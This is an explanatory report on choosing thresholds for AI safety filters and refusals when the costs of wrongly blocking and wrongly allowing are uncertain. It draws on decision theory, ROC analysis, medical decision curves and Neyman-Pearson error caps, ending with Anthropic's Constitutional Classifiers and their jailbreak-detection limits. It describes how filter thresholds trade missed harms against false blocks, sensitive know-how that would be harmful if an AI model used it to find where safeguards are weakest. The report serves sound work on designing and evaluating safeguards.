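# How to set a review threshold when the costs of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing are unknown or disputed

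## The two errors and the threshold that balances them

A review threshold is the level of estimated risk above which a review stops something. Banks apply one when they hold up a suspicious card payment, and doctors apply one when they decide which test results call for treatment. In artificial intelligence, developers train language models to decline certain requests. Many also run safety filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and stop some of them. A release review can also hold back a new model before it goes on sale. In this report, a *gate* is any review that determines whether a request, an output or a model goes through.

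A gate works from incomplete information, so it makes two kinds of mistake. If a pharmacology student asks how nerve agents act on the body and is refused, that is a *false block*, because the request was harmless. If someone planning a poisoning gets useful instructions, that is a *missed harm*. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, where a "positive" is a case that gets flagged. Lowering the threshold causes more false blocks and fewer missed harms, so the right threshold depends on how bad one error is relative to the other. The *cost ratio*, written R, is the cost of one missed harm divided by the cost of one false block. In AI, R is usually uncertain and often contested. When R is known, the problem has a short exact solution, and most proposals for the harder cases are either based on that solution or developed in reaction to it.

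People sometimes call the two mistakes an error of commission (doing what one should have left alone) and an error of omission (failing to do what one should have done). Which label fits which mistake depends on whose act is being judged. A gate acts by blocking, so its error of commission is the false block and its error of omission is the missed harm. If a company is being judged for releasing a model, the act is the release, so letting out a harmful model is the commission and withholding a harmless one is the omission. The events are the same either way, so the labels matter only to someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it, a moral question that calculating a threshold doesn't settle.

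### The rule for known costs

Take one request, and let p be the probability that it is harmful, given everything the gate can observe about it. Count one false block as a cost of 1, so that one missed harm costs R. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × R. Blocking is the cheaper choice when 1 − p is less than pR, which rearranges to:

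**block when p > 1/(1 + R)**

If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad, the threshold drops to 5%, and at 999 times it is 0.1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) contains the standard statement of this rule in machine learning. Elkan also points out a counterintuitive consequence of the rule, which is that it can be right to act as if a case belongs to the less likely class. For example, a bank can reasonably decline a very large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

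*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 1,000 people arrive at a hospital, 100 of them infected with COVID-19. Classing an infected person as healthy costs 19 times as much as classing a healthy person as infected. Of the 200 people with a high fever, 80 are infected, a 40% chance of infection. Among the other 800, the chance is 2.5%. The 5% threshold lies between the two, so the hospital should class everyone with a high fever as infected and everyone else as healthy. The total cost is 500, made up of 120 for the false alarms and 20 × 19 = 380 for the missed cases. Classing everyone as infected would cost 900, and classing everyone as healthy would cost 1,900. Even under the best policy, most of the people classed as infected (120 of 200) are healthy.

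The short formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost or benefit. When they do, the numerator of R becomes the difference in cost between allowing a harmful case and blocking it, and the denominator becomes the difference in cost between blocking a harmless case and allowing it. In Elkan's card-fraud example, refusing a fraudulent payment has a benefit because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. This benefit raises R and lowers the threshold.

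The rule also requires p to be a real probability. Many classifiers produce scores that rank cases well but are far too close to 0 or 1 to be accurate probabilities. For such scores, Elkan recommends finding the best cut-off by testing on real data instead of using the theoretical one.

### One million requests

Suppose that a chatbot service receives 1,000,000 requests and that 100 of them are harmful. The share of harmful cases is the *base rate*, written π, and here it is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The service can run its gate at either of two settings. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

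| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 99% |
| Missed harms | 10 | 1 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.4% | 5% |
| False blocks | about 4,000 | about 50,000 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Going from A to B averts 9 missed harms and adds about 46,000 false blocks, or about 5,110 false blocks per missed harm averted. This is the *break-even ratio*, the value of R at which the two settings are equally good. B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed harm is worse than 5,110 false blocks, and A is better for anyone who thinks it is less bad. At R = 1,000, the errors under A are together as bad as about 14,000 false blocks, and those under B as bad as about 51,000. At R = 10,000, the totals are about 104,000 for A and 60,000 for B.

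The probability rule gives the same result. B blocks about 46,000 requests that A allows, and 9 of them are harmful, so each has on average about a 1 in 5,110 chance of being harmful. Blocking them is better than allowing them if 1/(1 + R) is below that probability.

Whether preventing one harm justifies annoying 5,110 people depends on the harm. Nobody would annoy that many people to prevent an offensive joke, but doing so seems a small burden if it prevents real help towards a weapon that could kill thousands. Most disputes in AI concern harms between these two, or harms of unknown size.

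The break-even ratio depends heavily on the base rate, even when the gate itself doesn't change. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same two settings would differ by 90 missed harms for almost the same number of false blocks, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 511. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, it would be 0.51, so setting B would look better even to someone who thought a missed harm was about half as bad as a false block.

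This matters in practice because evaluators often build balanced test sets. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, on 2,332 synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. On English messages about social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up access or information), the system caught 92.5% of the harmful messages and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Of the messages it flagged, 95.7% were harmful. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, the same error rates would lower that share to about 18%, and moderators would mostly be reviewing harmless messages. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound for the share, which allows for sampling error, is 8.3%.

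Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, under reasonable assumptions about how rare attacks are. Frequency also matters when the error is wrongly allowing a request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that if a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests in some category, the damage depends heavily on how often people make such requests. It proposes multiplying each failure rate by an estimate of how common the category is in real conversations.

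Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless under these conditions. Provost and Fawcett note in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that where harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, never raising an alarm is 99.9% accurate. In the million-request example, having no gate is 99.99% accurate, while using setting A is 99.6% accurate.

A developer who trained a classifier on balanced data can correct its scores for real traffic. Elkan derived the adjustment, which assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless cases have changed but that each kind still looks the same. The calculation is simplest in odds. A score of 0.99 from a half-and-half training set means odds of 99 to 1. If the odds of harm in real traffic are 1 to 9,999, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. That would still justify a block at R = 5,110, where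 the threshold is about 0.02%. On the classifier's original scale, that threshold is a score of about 0.66, so a request with that score has only one chance in several thousand of being harmful.

### The trade-off curve

Settings A and B are two values of the same threshold. Each value gives two rates, the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of harmful requests caught. Plotting the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, for every threshold from highest to lowest, gives the *trade-off curve*, known in statistics as the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the gate blocks nothing, and ends at the top right, where it blocks everything. Setting A is the point (0.004, 0.90) and setting B is the point (0.05, 0.99). A perfect gate would be in the top left corner.

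The curve on its own contains no costs and no base rate. Provost and Fawcett bring these in as straight lines across the same graph, each joining points of equal expected cost. To find the slope of such a line, move right along the bottom axis by a small amount x. Per request received, that adds x(1 − π) false blocks, each costing 1. Move up by y and the gate averts yπ missed harms, each worth R. The two changes cancel when:

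**y/x = (1 − π)/(πR)**

On a smooth curve of the usual shape, steep at first and then flattening, the best threshold is the point where the curve has this slope. A high R makes the lines flatter and moves the best point right, towards more blocking, while a low base rate makes them steeper and moves it left. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 5 to 1. The slope is 5 if the two errors are equally costly, and 1/5 if missed harms are 25 times as costly.

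For the million requests, the slope is 9,999/R. The line from A to B rises 0.09 and runs 0.046, so its slope is about 1.96. Setting the two slopes equal again gives R ≈ 5,110. The ends of the curve are also options. Below R ≈ 44, even setting A does more harm than good, and the best policy is to have no gate. Above R ≈ 950,000, the best policy is to block every request, which means closing the service. In the very wide range between those limits, the choice is between A and B.

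The calculation also works in reverse, since anyone who picks a threshold acts as if R had a particular value or range of values, whether or not they thought about it. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows this for Youden's index, a popular way of setting cut-offs on medical tests. The index is the share of sick people the test catches plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus one, and the threshold with the highest total is chosen. This implies a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of patients who are sick, although the index's inventor thought it treated the two errors as equally undesirable. One missed patient counts as much as three false alarms if a quarter of the patients are sick, and the weighting is reversed if three quarters are. For the million requests, the index is 0.896 for setting A and 0.94 for setting B, so using it means choosing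 B, with an implied cost ratio of 9,999.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did choose their weights openly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, 2. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the team raised it after seeing extremely high miss rates. For one probe design, the change cut the miss rate on short attacks from 17.6% to 11.4% and raised the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts from 0.11% to 0.5%.

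The weights of 50 and 5 apply to error rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't imply that a single false block is ten times worse than a single missed attack. At a base rate of one attack in 10,000 requests, they imply R ≈ 1,000, and the earlier weights imply R ≈ 200. The actual base rate could be quite different, which would change the implied R.

### A different threshold or a better gate

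Moving the threshold shifts a classifier along a curve, where reducing one kind of error increases the other. A better classifier gives a new curve. If a gate could catch 99% of the harmful requests while blocking only 0.4% of the harmless ones, it would beat both A and B at every value of R, so we could prefer it without settling the cost ratio. Kramár and colleagues found large gains of this sort. With the weights held fixed, their simplest linear probe had a weighted test error of 6.18%, while the design they selected for further experiments had 2.64%. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model lowered the error further.

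A classifier with a good curve can still perform badly if its threshold is in the wrong place. In Tuzhykov's English messages about gambling harm, the system's risk score put every harmful message above every harmless one, which is a perfect curve. Yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages, and it flagged none of the harmless ones. On that test set, a lower cut-off on the same score would have caught every harmful message without blocking any harmless ones, so there was no need to retrain the classifier.

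Two curves can also cross, so which classifier is better depends on which part of the curve matters. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained an open language model as a safety classifier and ran it with and without writing out its reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless cases, the model caught 13.8% of harmful cases with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, and a strict threshold cannot separate confident mistakes from confident correct answers. In one example from a related model, the estimated probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe climbed from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The reasoning version therefore suits a service that can tolerate many false blocks, but not one that must keep them very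 rare. Developers most often report averaged measures of quality, which hide this difference.

### Probability and severity

So far R has been the same for every request. But harms vary greatly in size, so the rule requires a separate R, and a separate threshold, for each case. Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, describe this for card fraud, where the cost of missing a fraudulent payment is the amount of that payment.

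If a message has a 20% chance of being an insult, and letting an insult through would be twice as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/3, so the gate should allow the message. If another message has a 1% chance of being a serious request for help with a weapon, and letting such a request through would be 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the gate should block it. A filter that uses only probability, with a single cut-off anywhere between 1% and 20%, would block the first message and allow the second.

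Google's Gemini API, which outside developers use to build on its Gemini models, has filters of this sort. According to Google's *Safety settings* documentation, in the version current in October 2026, the API rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks based on that rating rather than the severity of the harm. The page gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might consider the second more severe. Developers can set the filters to block at high probability only, at medium and above, or at low and above. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these adjustable filters are off by default because Google relies on the models' own training for most uses.

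Severity still matters indirectly, because a developer can choose a stricter level for dangerous content than for harassment, which amounts to a different R for each category. Protections against the gravest harms, such as content that endangers children, also stay on whatever the developer chooses. Within a category, though, a mild case and a terrible one with the same probability rating get the same treatment.

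Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a cloud version that scores separately how likely content is to be harmful and how harmful it might be. The default method in the cloud API uses both scores and blocks content when either reaches the chosen level. (The point-and-click console for the same service uses probability alone.) This differs from the expected-cost rule, which would weight the size of the harm by its probability. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and medical or historical discussion of violence as an example of low probability with high severity. A filter that blocks when either score is "high" stops both. The expected-cost rule could let both through, the insults because any harm would be small and the discussion of violence because it is almost certainly harmless.

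## When the costs are unknown: averaging over possible cost ratios

Someone who doesn't know R can usually still say which values are likelier than others. Bayesian decision theory expresses such opinions as probabilities and recommends the option with the lowest expected cost. Let F be the cost of one false block and M the cost of one missed harm, both uncertain. Write E[F] and E[M] for their expected values, meaning the averages of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The rule for known costs then applies with these averages in place of exact values, so the gate should block a request that has probability p of being harmful when:

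**p > E[F] / (E[F] + E[M])**

Only the expected cost of each kind of error affects the choice of threshold. Someone who is certain that a missed harm costs 10,000 should choose the same threshold as someone who thinks it equally likely to cost nothing or 20,000.

Choosing the setting that is best at the most likely value of R can therefore be a mistake. In the million-request example, settings A and B are equally good at R ≈ 5,110, and B is better above that. Suppose the cost of a false block is fixed at 1, and R has a 90% chance of being 100 and a 10% chance of being 100,000. The mean of R is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,090, so B has the lower expected cost, even though A is better at the most likely value.

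| | Cost if R = 100 (90% chance) | Cost if R = 100,000 (10% chance) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 5,000 | 1,004,000 | 104,900 |
| Setting B | 50,100 | 150,000 | 60,100 |

Nine times out of ten, choosing B costs about ten times as much as choosing A. B still has the lower average cost because it saves so much in the remaining case, and this holds as long as the chance of the high value is above about 5%.

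The rule assumes that learning whether a request is harmful would reveal nothing about how costly the errors are, which can be false. Suppose the million requests contain either 50 or 150 harmful ones, and R is either 1,000 or 9,000, with each value equally likely. If the number of harmful requests and R are unrelated, their averages are 100 and 5,000, and moving from A to B averts expected harm worth 0.09 × 100 × 5,000 = 45,000 false blocks. The move adds about 46,000 false blocks, so A is slightly better. But skilled attackers might both send more requests and do more damage with each success. If 150 harmful requests always go with R = 9,000, and 50 with R = 1,000, the expected harm averted rises to 63,000 false blocks, and B is clearly better. When frequency and cost are related in this way, one has to average their product rather than multiply their separate averages.

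### Why averaging the ratios goes wrong

So far the cost of a false block has been fixed at 1. If it is uncertain too, the correct cost ratio is E[M]/E[F], the ratio of the expected costs. Calculating R for each possibility and averaging the results can give a very different number.

Suppose a missed harm costs 1,000, and a false block costs either 1 or 100 with equal probability. R is then either 1,000 or 10, and the mean ratio is 505. The expected cost of a false block is 50.5, so the ratio of expected costs is 1,000/50.5, or about 20. The correct threshold is about 4.8%, while using the mean ratio would give 0.2%. For a request with a 1% chance of being harmful, blocking has an expected cost of about 50 and allowing has an expected cost of 10. The gate should allow the request, but it would block it if it used the mean ratio.

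Health economists met the same problem when they divided the uncertain cost of a treatment by its uncertain effect. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) showed that the ratio of means, not the mean of the ratios, follows from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis, and that using the mean of the ratios can lead to economically inefficient choices. The size of the error varies. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a forum post on charity evaluation, lists published estimates in which the two methods gave 54 and 31 in one case and 19 and 12 in another, and one in which the correction changed the result by an order of magnitude. The gap is widest when there is a very small chance of a very large effect, as is often the case with serious misuse of AI.

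This is the same mistake as in the two-envelope paradox. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, and you pick one at random. If yours holds x, the other holds 2x or x/2 with equal probability, an average of 1.25x, so it seems that you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains that on one reading of the argument, x is a unit of measurement that changes size. It is smaller when the other envelope holds 2x than when it holds x/2. Ackermans also proves that a varying unit is harmless if, roughly, its expected size is the same in each of the cases being averaged. For a gate, this means that averaging R is safe if the expected cost of a false block is the same whatever R turns out to be. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because R is 1,000 only when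 a false block costs 1.

A probability distribution over R is therefore not enough to choose a threshold. In the earlier example, R had a 90% chance of being 100 and a 10% chance of being 100,000, and the cost of a false block was fixed. If we instead fix the cost of a missed harm at 1, a false block costs 0.01 with 90% probability and 0.00001 with 10% probability, or about 0.009 on average. The ratio of expected costs is then about 111, and A is better. The recommendation reverses even though the probabilities of the two values of R are the same, because a high R now means that false blocks are trivial rather than that missed harms are terrible.

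The remedy is to estimate both costs in a third unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life, and divide one by the other only at the end. This works when the uncertainty is about facts, such as how many customers leave after a wrong refusal or how often a set of instructions leads to an attack. It is harder when the uncertainty is about values. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* discusses a case from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. Suppose a chicken's interests count either 1% as much as a human's or not at all, with equal chances. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number. The average is therefore astronomical, and humans take priority almost regardless of how many of each could be helped.

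The essay holds human welfare fixed, because people know its value directly and understand the value of animal welfare only by comparison with it. A similar argument would favour measuring costs in units of false blocks, which are familiar and happen every day, though their cost also varies a great deal. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* argues that the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is between moral theories, because they have no common unit. If so, averaging can still be used when costs are unknown, but not when people dispute them because they hold different moral theories.

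### Choosing a classifier before anyone sets the threshold

Only the expected costs of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing matter when setting a single threshold. The full range of possible costs matters when a developer has to choose a classifier now and someone else will set the threshold later, as when a company sells a filter and lets its customers choose how strict it is.

Medical researchers have a graphical method for this, decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because it reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That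 is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method then computes a *net benefit* at each threshold. With R in place of the threshold odds, the formula is:

**net benefit = π × (share of harmful cases caught) − (1 − π) × (share of harmless cases blocked) / R**

Net benefit is measured in harmful cases caught. In a hypothetical study that Vickers and colleagues use, 10% of the men have dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men. At R = 9, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of zero at the same R. A statistical model in the same study has a higher net benefit than either option at every threshold above 2 or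 3%. Vickers and colleagues consider lower thresholds hard to justify for a procedure as unpleasant as a prostate biopsy, and thresholds above 20% unreasonable, so doctors who disagree about R within those limits can still agree to use the model.

For the million requests, setting A has a net benefit of 90 − 4,000/R and setting B has 99 − 50,000/R. At R = 1,000 these are 86 and 49, and at R = 10,000 they are 89.6 and 94. A is better when R is below about 5,110, and B is better above that. If all the plausible values of R fall on one side of that point, we can choose without assigning probabilities. If they fall on both sides, we have to decide how much weight to give each part of the range.

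Averaging the net benefits over different values of R brings back the problem of units. Net benefit is measured in harms caught, so the average treats a caught harm as worth the same in every scenario. With the 90% and 10% chances used earlier, the average is 54 for A and −351 for B, so A wins. That result is correct if the doubt is about how bad false blocks are, but wrong if it is about how bad missed harms are.

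Many developers avoid the question of costs by comparing classifiers on the area under the trade-off curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Hand (2009) showed in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUC contains a hidden assumption about costs, though it seems objective because nobody has to state them. If each threshold is the best one for some cost ratio, AUC amounts to an average loss over many cost ratios. The weight on each ratio comes from the classifier's own distribution of scores, so two classifiers get different weights. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller.

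Hand proposed the H measure, which applies the same weights to every classifier. Researchers should state their own weights if they can, and also report a version with standard weights. The standard is a bell-like curve over thresholds from 0 to 100% that peaks at 50%. It is close to useless for gates against rare and serious harms, because thresholds below 1%, where R is above 99, get only about 0.03% of the total weight. A follow-up paper, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), replaced the standard with a lopsided curve for problems in which one class is much more common than the other, and acknowledged that no choice of weights can be fully objective for every problem.

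Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) defended the AUC in *Threshold Choice Methods*, arguing that expected loss depends on how people will set the threshold as well as on the costs. In one of their examples, the first model has an AUC of 0.79 and the second has 0.67. With all cost ratios weighted in the same way, the second model has the lower expected loss (0.231 against 0.328) if users treat the scores as probabilities and set the threshold from the costs. If users instead flag a fixed share of cases, with the share determined by the costs, the first model has the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248), as the AUC predicts. But at R = 999 this second practice would mean flagging 99.9% of all cases, so the defence is weak for gates that look for rare harms. The AUC is easier to defend where capacity is limited, for instance when the number of requests a team of human reviewers can check each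 day is limited and keeps changing.

### Scores for a stated range of costs

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler way to state the weights. It builds on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Up to a constant factor, this score equals the average regret if every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely and the user always picks the threshold that fits the costs. Regret is the extra cost compared with a classifier that makes no errors. Medical statisticians had objected that no doctor would consider most of those thresholds, so the new *bounded-threshold* scores average only over a stated interval, such as 5% to 20%.

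The first step is to move every predicted probability that lies outside the interval to the nearest end of it, and compute the Brier score. The second is to do the same with the actual outcomes in place of the predictions. The final score is the first result minus the second, divided by the width of the interval. It ignores differences between predictions that could not affect a decision. If the upper end of the interval is 3%, a healthy patient with a predicted risk of 20% counts the same as one with a predicted risk of 60%, because every threshold in the interval would lead to treatment for both. A second version uses log loss, another common score, and spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds.

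The paper tests the method on breast cancer prevention. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen when a woman's estimated risk is high enough, but they disagree on the threshold. An older standard is 1.66%, other sources use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. These thresholds correspond to values of R from about 32 to 59. Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from a US screening consortium. Two were logistic regressions, and two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had adjusted one of the XGBoost models to focus on the 2% threshold.

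| | Other three models | Model adjusted to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.574 to 0.606 | 0.591 |
| Brier score, all thresholds (lower is better) | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, all thresholds (lower is better) | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

Across all thresholds, the adjusted model was clearly the worst on both scores. Within the disputed range it was the best, with about 18% less regret on the Brier version and 20% less on the log version, and moderate changes to the ends of the range didn't alter the ranking. The comparison didn't require deciding which guideline was right. The choice of range seldom comes up in published research, because few researchers use scores of this kind. The paper includes a survey, done with a language model, of 2,610 papers from three machine learning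 conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Fewer than 15% reported the Brier score or log loss.

The breast cancer case is an easy one, since the highest plausible R is less than twice the lowest. The scores also assume that an undetected case does the same damage in every scenario and that only the cost of acting varies, an assumption the authors list as a limitation. It suits patients who agree about survival but disagree about side effects. For AI gates, the larger doubt is usually about the missed harm. If R could be anywhere from 100 to 100,000, the choice between A and B depends entirely on how one spreads the weight and which cost one holds fixed:

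| Weight spread evenly over | Cost held fixed | Ratio of expected costs | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (bounded Brier score) | Missed harm | about 200 | A |
| Log-odds of thresholds (bounded log loss) | Missed harm | about 690 | A |
| Logarithm of R | False block | about 14,500 | B |
| R itself | False block | 50,050 | B |

Each row could seem like a neutral way to express "somewhere between 100 and 100,000". When the range is this wide, knowing only its two ends does very little to determine the threshold.

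### Harms with a long tail

Another weakness of the mean is that an unlikely value can make up most of it when harms vary enormously in size. In the example with the 90% and 10% chances, the less likely value supplies 99% of the mean. If there were also a one in 10,000 chance that R is 10 billion, that alone would add a million to the mean, and blocking every request is the best policy once the mean exceeds about 950,000. R could be that high for an attack that kills 1,000 people, if a death counts as ten million dollars and a false block costs one dollar.

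Under a power law, a common model for the size of disasters, a small change in the tail can change the mean greatly. Suppose the chance that R exceeds any number x above 100 is (100/x)^a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1.1, the median of R is about 188 and the mean is 1,100, which favours setting A. If a is 1.01, the median is about 199 and the mean is 10,100, which favours setting B. The two distributions are almost identical except at the far end. The chance that R exceeds 5,110 is 1.3% in the first and 1.9% in the second, and there are too few serious incidents on record to tell which distribution is right.

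If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so A and B both have infinite expected cost. The rule then can't rank them, even though B lets through a tenth as many harmful requests. Ackermans treats infinite expectations as a separate source of paradox in the envelope problem, one that choosing a better unit doesn't remove.

Real harms have some upper limit, so one response is to state it, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit. In the case where a is 1.01, counting every loss above a billion as a billion cuts the mean from 10,100 to about 1,600, and the better setting changes from B to A. Splitting requests into categories is more helpful. If the extreme losses can come only from requests about weapons, those requests can have their own threshold, and the threshold for all other requests no longer has to account for those losses. Within the weapons category, the mean still depends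 on the events that people know least about. This is one reason some prefer rules that don't need a mean, such as a fixed limit on one of the error rates.

### When to study the costs first

Research on costs can reduce the uncertainty, but it is worth doing only if the result could change the choice of setting. For settings A and B, the result would have to be able to move the ratio of expected costs across 5,110. If R could be anything from 10 to 5,000, finding its exact value would not change the choice.

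When a study's result could change the choice, the same arithmetic gives the most that the study can be worth. With a 90% chance that R is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 100,000, and a false block again costing 1, the best choice without research is B. A perfect study would have a 90% chance of finding that R = 100, in which case the service would switch to A and save about 45,100. Otherwise it would keep B and save nothing. A perfect study is therefore worth 0.9 × 45,100, or about 40,600 false blocks per million requests. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information.

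A weak study can be worth nothing if neither result would change the choice of setting. Suppose a study reports "high" or "low" and is right 60% of the time. A report of "low" lowers the chance that R is 100,000 from 10% to 6.9%. That is still above the 5% at which the two settings tie, so the service would keep B whichever result it got. If the study is right 80% of the time, a report of "low" lowers the chance to 2.7%, and A becomes the better choice. The study is then worth about 15,400 false blocks per million requests.

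These calculations don't use statistical significance. Vickers and colleagues give the example of someone hurrying home with records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. The 30-minute route is the better choice even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They add that confidence intervals can still help decide whether more research is needed.

Sometimes it is more useful to study the traffic than the costs. Suppose everyone agrees that R is between 1,000 and 4,000, but the million requests are equally likely to contain 100 or 1,000 harmful ones. The expected number is 550, which puts the break-even ratio at about 930, so B is better for every R in the agreed range and further argument about R can't change the choice. Counting the harmful requests could change it, because if there are only 100, the break-even ratio rises to 5,110 and the service should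 switch to A.

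## Capping one error rate instead of stating the costs

An *error cap* is an upper limit on one error rate. Whoever runs the gate decides how often it may make one kind of mistake, then makes the other kind as rare as possible within that limit. Nobody has to estimate what either mistake costs.

The method comes from statistical testing. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that a test based on probability could show whether any particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, for instance by rejecting true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times. For a gate with a cap α on false blocks, their rule is:

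**catch the largest possible share of harmful requests while blocking at most a share α of harmless ones**

Neyman and Pearson also proved which requests to block. Their rule ranks each request by the probability of seeing it among harmful requests divided by the probability of seeing it among harmless ones, then blocks from the highest ratio down until the allowance of false blocks runs out. In practice, a classifier's score stands in for the ratio. Provost and Fawcett compare classifiers' trade-off curves at the maximum allowed share of false blocks and choose the classifier whose curve is highest there.

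People who disagree about R can still agree on a cap. Only harmless requests count towards a cap on false blocks, so a developer can set the threshold from a sample of harmless traffic, without knowing the base rate. The method works even if the expected cost of a missed harm is infinite. Outsiders can also check the result by running the gate on harmless requests and counting the blocks. To check that a company had minimised expected cost, they would first have to settle what the costs were.

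Sometimes the limit is the number of cases reviewers can check. Suppose a gate sends everything it flags to a team that can check 5,000 cases a day. With a million requests a day, the team can handle setting A, which flags about 4,090 cases, but not setting B, which flags about 50,100. Provost and Fawcett treat this limit as closely related to the error cap, except that it is a number of cases instead of a percentage. If traffic doubles, even setting A flags more cases than the team can check.

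### Making sure that the cap holds

If a threshold is set so that the gate just meets a 5% cap on a sample of harmless cases, its true error rate will be above 5% about half the time, because the rate in a sample varies around the true rate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, a standard way of reusing data for testing, did no better.

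Their solution is to set aside some harmless cases that played no part in training, rank them by score, and choose a threshold strict enough that the chance of exceeding the cap is at most δ. The number of cases set aside, n, must satisfy:

**n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)**

A 5% cap with a 5% chance of failure requires at least 59 cases. A 0.5% cap with the same chance of failure requires at least 598. With only 598 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, so the gate may block none of them. With 5,000 cases it may block 16, although 0.5% of 5,000 is 25. The method works with any classifier that produces a score, but it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample.

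### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a system in which the AI company Anthropic set thresholds with error caps. The company built one filter for the requests sent to a Claude model and another for its answers. It trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version with published thresholds covered chemical weapons.

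The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters. It chose the one that detected the most *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) in a test set, subject to limits on false blocks in three sets of harmless requests:

| Harmless requests | Limit on false blocks |
|---|---|
| Longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | 0.5 percentage points more than without the filters |
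| Single messages from WildChat | 5% in total |
| OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse | 5 percentage points more than without the filters |

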